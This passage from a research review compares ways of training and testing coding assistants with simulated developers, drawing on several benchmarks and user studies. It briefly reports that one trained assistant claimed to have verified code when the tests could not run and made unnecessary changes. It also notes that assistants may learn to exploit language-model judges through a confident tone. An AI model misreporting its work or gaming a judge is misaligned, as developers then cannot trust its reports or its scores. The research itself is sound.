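The easiest way to test whether the training carries over is to have a different language model play the developer while keeping the tasks the same. Kong and colleagues did this with InfoPO, which rewards the assistant for questions that change its next message, and reported that the method remained robust. In the LOGIGEN experiments, however, one assistant's score fell sharply when a different model played the customer.

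*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* reports results for PPP, whose rewards cover the task, the user's effort and the user's preferences. GPT-5-Nano simulated the user during training, and four other OpenAI models did so in testing, where the task was to find the functions that need changing.

| Who plays the user | Task score | Proactivity | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (as in training) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
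| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 89.45 | 83.25 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.66 | 85.55 | 83.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 86.90 | 95.88 |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 74.85 | 92.12 |

The task score stays within 3.4 points and well above the 38.59 that the untrained model reached with GPT-5-Nano. Proactivity varies by almost 15 points, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model that plays the user also rates how much effort each question takes, so replacing it changes both the conversation and the judge. The comparison leaves out the untrained model with the other four users, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the gain carried over.

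The PPP researchers also held back eight user preferences from training, such as wanting questions only in Italian, in capital letters, or with a joke in them. Compliance with these new preferences rose as training went on. Without the preference reward, it rose at first and then declined after about 100 steps. This is encouraging, but following an unfamiliar instruction about style is a different skill from finding out what someone has left unsaid.

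All five simulated users had the same kind of instructions and could look up answers in the same full issue. Changing the model that plays the user changes the simulated user's wording and judgment, but a real developer may also be impatient, distracted or unable to answer.

### Developers who are harder to work with

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated users with four bad habits, drawing on research into difficult customers and on recorded chats with language models. If the assistant asked about the grace period in `late_fee`, the impatient user might, after a few delays, reply "three days, now get on with it". The digressive user might answer, then ask for travel tips and complain if the assistant ignored that request. The incomplete user might send only "no fee up to thr". The fourth user asks for things the assistant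 can't do.

They tried these users on several benchmarks, including the programming tasks of ColBench. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs, for three models used without further training.

| Simulated developer | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 50.3 | 46.1 | 29.4 |
| Impatient | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Digressive | 46.2 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
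| Incomplete messages | 46.9 | 40.1 | 23.8 |
| Impossible requests | 49.4 | 46.5 | 36.2 |

Digressions and incomplete messages lowered all three models' scores by 3.4 to 7.1 points. Impatience lowered the scores of two of them. The Qwen model scored almost seven points higher when the developer also made impossible requests. Those requests may have revealed something about the program, or scores on this benchmark may simply vary by several points, in which case the smaller drops may be noise too.

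Shim and colleagues designed their simulator to eventually convey all the necessary information, so if a message breaks off halfway, the simulated developer tries again later. The assistant therefore loses time more than information. In ColBench, which allows ten rounds, a developer who spends three on small talk leaves seven for questions and code. Training only with a focused developer gives an assistant no reason to ask its most important question first.

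Shim and colleagues also ran a training experiment, but it covered travel and restaurant bookings and used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GPT-4.1-mini's successful conversations with cooperative users. The trained model completed 91.6% of bookings for cooperative users, but only 73.0% when users sent incomplete messages and 61.2% when they made impossible requests. When the training data also included equal shares of the four difficult types of user, the model completed 78.4% of bookings with incomplete messages, 85.7% with impossible requests, and 93.5% with cooperative users.

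So training a model with difficult users can teach it to deal with them without visibly worsening its work with easy ones. The same approach would be simple to try in ColBench by changing the simulated developer's prompt. The tests wouldn't have to change, because the developer's mood doesn't affect what `late_fee` should return.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to ordinary work with a coding assistant. Both only evaluate finished assistants, so they show what a trained assistant would have to handle, but not whether training with hidden tests would help.

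Raghavendra and colleagues ran each of 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks in two versions. In one, the assistant got the complete description at the start. In the other, it had to get the requirements from their simulated developer, who revealed them gradually by criticising its code. The same checks scored both versions.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of tasks when given complete descriptions but 26.7% when given the requirements gradually, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Three weaker models also scored lower with gradual requirements, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than three points. The scores for gradual requirements average two runs, each with a different model as the developer, while the scores for complete descriptions come from one run. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's lower score runs from about 20% to 34%, but the drop is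 still clear for the two best models.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral developer, who hands over the requirements when the assistant asks for them. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this developer, compared with 22.7% with the fussy one in the matching run. Most of its drop from 50.7% therefore came with the move to a conversation, even one with a fairly cooperative developer.

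GPT-5.5 classified the causes of failure and could give each failed attempt more than one label. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in implementing requirements that the assistant had understood, and another third were for requirements that the developer had stated but the assistant then forgot. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, and requirements that the simulator never revealed, discussed earlier, made up about 12%.

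Better questions could directly address at most the last two groups, roughly a quarter of the labels. In a separate check that supports this, Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model judge how much of each task's goal the assistant's code had addressed by the end. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 all averaged over 90%, yet most of their submissions failed. The models usually identified what the developer wanted but didn't produce working code for it.

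An assistant would fail hidden tests if it forgot a requirement, just as it would if it never asked about it. For example, an assistant that learns about the cap of 50 in round two and omits it in round eight fails the cap test. In principle, a final reward could therefore train memory as well as asking. But a function of at most 50 lines gives little practice at remembering requirements, because the assistant can write the whole function right after the last answer. By contrast, in one of the longest sessions in *SWE-INTERACT*, the developer sent 27 messages and the assistant took over a thousand steps.

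Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated developer's expertise in *SWE-JOURNEY*. They used language models to create 30 long tasks, averaging about 20 subtasks each, and derived four types of user from recorded Claude Code sessions. One type, a non-coder, describes symptoms vaguely and sometimes asks for something mistaken or even destructive. Another, a software architect, knows what to ask for and how to check it. The table averages the results of thirteen assistants.

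| Simulated user | Messages per session | Tests passed for requested functions (%) | Tests still passed for existing functions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 23.0 | 84.6 |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 30.5 | 85.8 |
| New developer | 25.8 | 35.6 | 88.2 |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.5 | 97.5 |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row, so the assistants could do much more of the work than they did for non-coders. With architects, Claude Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the tests for requested functions. Deng and colleagues also gave eleven of the assistants all the requirements in a single message. Each did worse than with the architect and better than with the other three users. Assistants can thus do better or worse in a conversation than with a complete written description, depending on the user.

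Some of the 55-point gap may come from the simulation. All four simulated users can inspect the repository and check whether the code passes a subtask's tests. If the architect makes more use of those results, its corrections contain information a real architect wouldn't have. Sessions also end when the user loses confidence in the assistant, but the full set of tests still runs afterwards. A non-coder who gives up early probably never requests some of the functions those tests check.

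In Deng and colleagues' results, how often a model asked for input was by itself a poor guide to how many tests it passed, though they name asking as one of the abilities that separate good assistants from bad ones. Opus 5 asked in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, yet they passed almost the same share of tests for requested functions, 52.2% and 51.5%. Hy3, a cheaper model, asked in 54% of its turns and passed 38.7%.

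ColBench's simulated developer resembles the architect more than the non-coder, because it can read the reference program and answer any question about its behaviour. An assistant trained with it could learn to ask whether `days_late` is always a whole number, a question that the head of a billing department may not understand even if they know the cap.

### Simulated developers from recorded sessions

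Researchers can base a simulated developer on a real person's messages instead of an invented personality. But each message responds to what one particular assistant did, so replaying the messages in sequence to a different assistant soon stops making sense. For example, a developer who wrote "undo that commit" would not have written it to an assistant that never committed anything.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns 11,260 recorded sessions into 109 tasks. Each task includes the restored repository, the user's real opening request, and instructions that link each later message to the circumstances that justify it. After every turn by the new assistant, a language model checks whether one of those circumstances has arisen. If none has, it sends no message, which is the default.

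Four people then compared pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulation in 46% of 312 judgments. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the margin of error, so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

A simulated user can sound human and still not convey everything the original user wanted. Wu and colleagues' simulated user conveyed about 73% of the original user's requests by their weighted count, and the share was nearly the same for most of the assistants. That consistency helps make comparisons between assistants fair. The missing requests would matter more in training, because hidden tests for them would fail an assistant that had done everything it was told.

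Wu and colleagues had tests for each task but didn't rely on them for the main score. They note that tests can be unfair or incomplete, and that fixed tests can miss requirements that come up later in the session. Instead, a language model scores the final code against a list of goals, using test results as evidence. Real sessions may therefore be more useful for modelling developers than for providing rewards. Fewer than 1% of the sessions passed the filters, which favoured clear goals and measurable outcomes, so the sample is also selective.

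*SWE-WhatIf* describes a simulated developer with more freedom to adapt to a new assistant. Language models read a recorded session and extract the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria for accepting each one, and the conditions that led the user to raise or drop it. For example, if the recorded user saw a late fee of 300 and demanded a cap of 50, the cap becomes a desired outcome, and the simulated developer doesn't complain if the new assistant's draft already includes it. After each turn, the simulator checks the assistant's work against the acceptance criteria, updates its record of which outcomes are still open, and writes the next message in the user's style.

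The researchers used 89 recorded sessions to test how realistic the simulated developers were. A language model rated, from 0 to 100, how similar each simulated reply was to the real user's reply at the same point. The researchers also replayed every session with two versions of an assistant, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. If the simulated developer is realistic, the second version should score better after accounting for the number of messages the user had to send.

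| Simulated developer | Similarity, one reply | Similarity, three replies in a row | Wins for the assistant that avoids the mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the user's goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1 |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6 |
| *SWE-Together* | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3 |

The last column matters most for training because GRPO can reinforce good behaviour only if that behaviour tends to score higher within a group. With the developer from *SWE-INTERACT*, the assistant that avoided known mistakes won about half the time, which is what chance would give. Its advantage was statistically significant only with the *SWE-WhatIf* developer, and even then it won only about two comparisons in three. These scores came from a language model's judgment of goals and a count of messages, not from hidden tests, so an assistant that causes needless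 annoyance could still pass every hidden test.

The simulated developers also failed in different ways. When the new assistant departed from the recorded path, the *SWE-Together* developer often had no suitable message to send. In 96% of its replays, it at least once let the assistant continue where the real user had stepped in. The *SWE-INTERACT* developer asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted, such as another review or another run of the checks, in 70% of its replays. *SWE-WhatIf* reduced that share only to 52%.

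Sixteen people who use coding assistants read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Several found their simulated selves too formal or too insistent.

A simulated developer built from a recording can respond only to matters for which the recording has evidence, which limits its use for teaching an assistant to ask questions. If nobody mentioned negative balances in the original session, it has no basis for answering a question about them, whereas ColBench's developer can look up the rule in the reference program. So far, researchers have used both kinds of replay to compare assistants, not to train them.

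### Programmers in place of the simulation

The most direct evidence on coding comes from a user study of PPP. Thirty-three people with programming experience took part in 300 sessions, covering 100 SWE-bench issues with each of three assistants: the trained 36-billion-parameter model, the same model before training, and GPT-5. Participants didn't know which assistant they were using. Each session opened with a short message, and participants then answered questions and asked for changes until they considered the task complete.

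| Assistant | Overall rating | Problems resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.45 | 70 |
| After training | 3.75 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85 |

Training brought the model's rating almost level with GPT-5's, but the model resolved only one percentage point more of the problems than before. People seem to have rated it higher because of how it worked with them. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two models, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. They also felt that it followed their preferences more often than either of the others.

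Participants also complained that some questions were too general, too numerous or repetitive. When they couldn't supply a detail, the assistant sometimes kept asking for it. It also made unnecessary changes and said it had verified code when the tests couldn't run.

Questions that took the user a lot of effort stayed rare in training, but with real people the trained model asked more such questions than the other assistants did. The researchers attribute this partly to a difference between simulated and real effort. The simulator counts any question as easy if the full issue contains the answer, while a person still has to read the issue, find the answer and type it.

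The study has two limitations as evidence about training on unit tests. The model had trained mainly on finding the right functions, with no hidden tests in its reward, so the unchanged resolution rate doesn't show what training on test results would have achieved. The participants also worked on somebody else's bug, with no wishes of their own, and the interface showed them the full issue and the reference fix, much as a simulated developer sees them.

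Seeing the correct fix may have helped the people a great deal. With a simulated user and vague requests, the model solved 29% of the same 100 issues before training and about 36% after. With people, both versions solved about 70%, more than the 55.8% the untrained version solved from the original, precise issues. Someone who can compare the code with a correct fix can keep sending corrections until the two agree, which would make up for many questions the assistant failed to ask.

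### Simulators trained on human messages

All the training experiments with a simulated developer in the earlier sections used a language model prompted to play the developer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is good enough. They trained the same assistant against several simulated users, kept everything else the same, and then tested the resulting assistants with people.

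The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and its simulated users were all built on Qwen2.5-14B. Some were prompted to act as users, with or without a persona such as an impatient user. Another was first trained on WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, to predict what people write. After each conversation of up to five rounds, two language models scored the assistant, and GRPO used the average score as the reward.

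In the user study, 283 participants worked on writing tasks such as blog posts. Each saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five rounds and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user.

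Suh and colleagues also compared these methods with single-turn training, which needs no simulated user. The assistant sees the beginning of a real recorded conversation, writes the next reply and is scored on that reply alone. The table shows the judges' scores, from 0 to 100, when each trained assistant talked to different simulated users. Only scores within a row are comparable, since some users are easier to please than others.

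| Simulated user in the test | Trained with simple prompted user | Trained with prompted personas | Single-turn training | Trained with human-trained user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompted user | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Human-trained user | 72.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Human-trained user, newer data | 73.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

All four assistants look about equally good with the simple prompted user. The differences appear only with users that write more like people. A research team that tests its assistant with the simulator it was trained with would see only the first row and miss these differences.

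Only training with the human-trained simulator consistently matched or beat single-turn training. On WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, these two methods practically tied, while single-turn training beat training with any prompted user. Each WildBench test scores one reply to a fixed conversation, which favours single-turn training, and a question earns no credit even if its answer would have helped later. Using a larger model as the prompted user didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger human-trained simulator did.

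Training on whole conversations with a prompted user gave worse results on WildBench than training on single replies to real people. This raises some doubt about the method in this report, since one argument for scoring whole conversations was that scoring single replies discourages questions.

How far the finding applies to hidden tests is uncertain because language-model judges supplied the reward. A judge may give higher scores for a confident tone or a neat layout, and an assistant can learn to exploit this within the narrow range of conversations that a prompted user produces. A test of `late_fee(30, 1000)` checks only the number the code returns, so a prompted developer's stilted prose may do little harm if it gives the right cap when asked. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between their trained assistants on coding or mathematics, and suggest that success there depends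 mostly on problem-solving. But since WildBench can't reward clarifying questions, the result doesn't show what happens when a request omits the cap.

Tests could also hide the same weakness, since they can't detect whether an assistant has learned to get every rule at once from an obliging prompted developer. Suh and colleagues found that prompted users almost never end a conversation themselves, which makes them unusually patient with an assistant that is learning how much it can ask.

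A human-trained simulator would fix some of this but might cause a different problem. It withholds information and answers ambiguously, as people do, while hidden tests require answers that agree with the reference program. If the simulator gives the cap as 60 and the reference program uses a different number, an assistant that follows the simulator's answer fails the cap test. Unlike a fixed set of tests, Suh and colleagues' judges could adjust to whatever the conversation contained.
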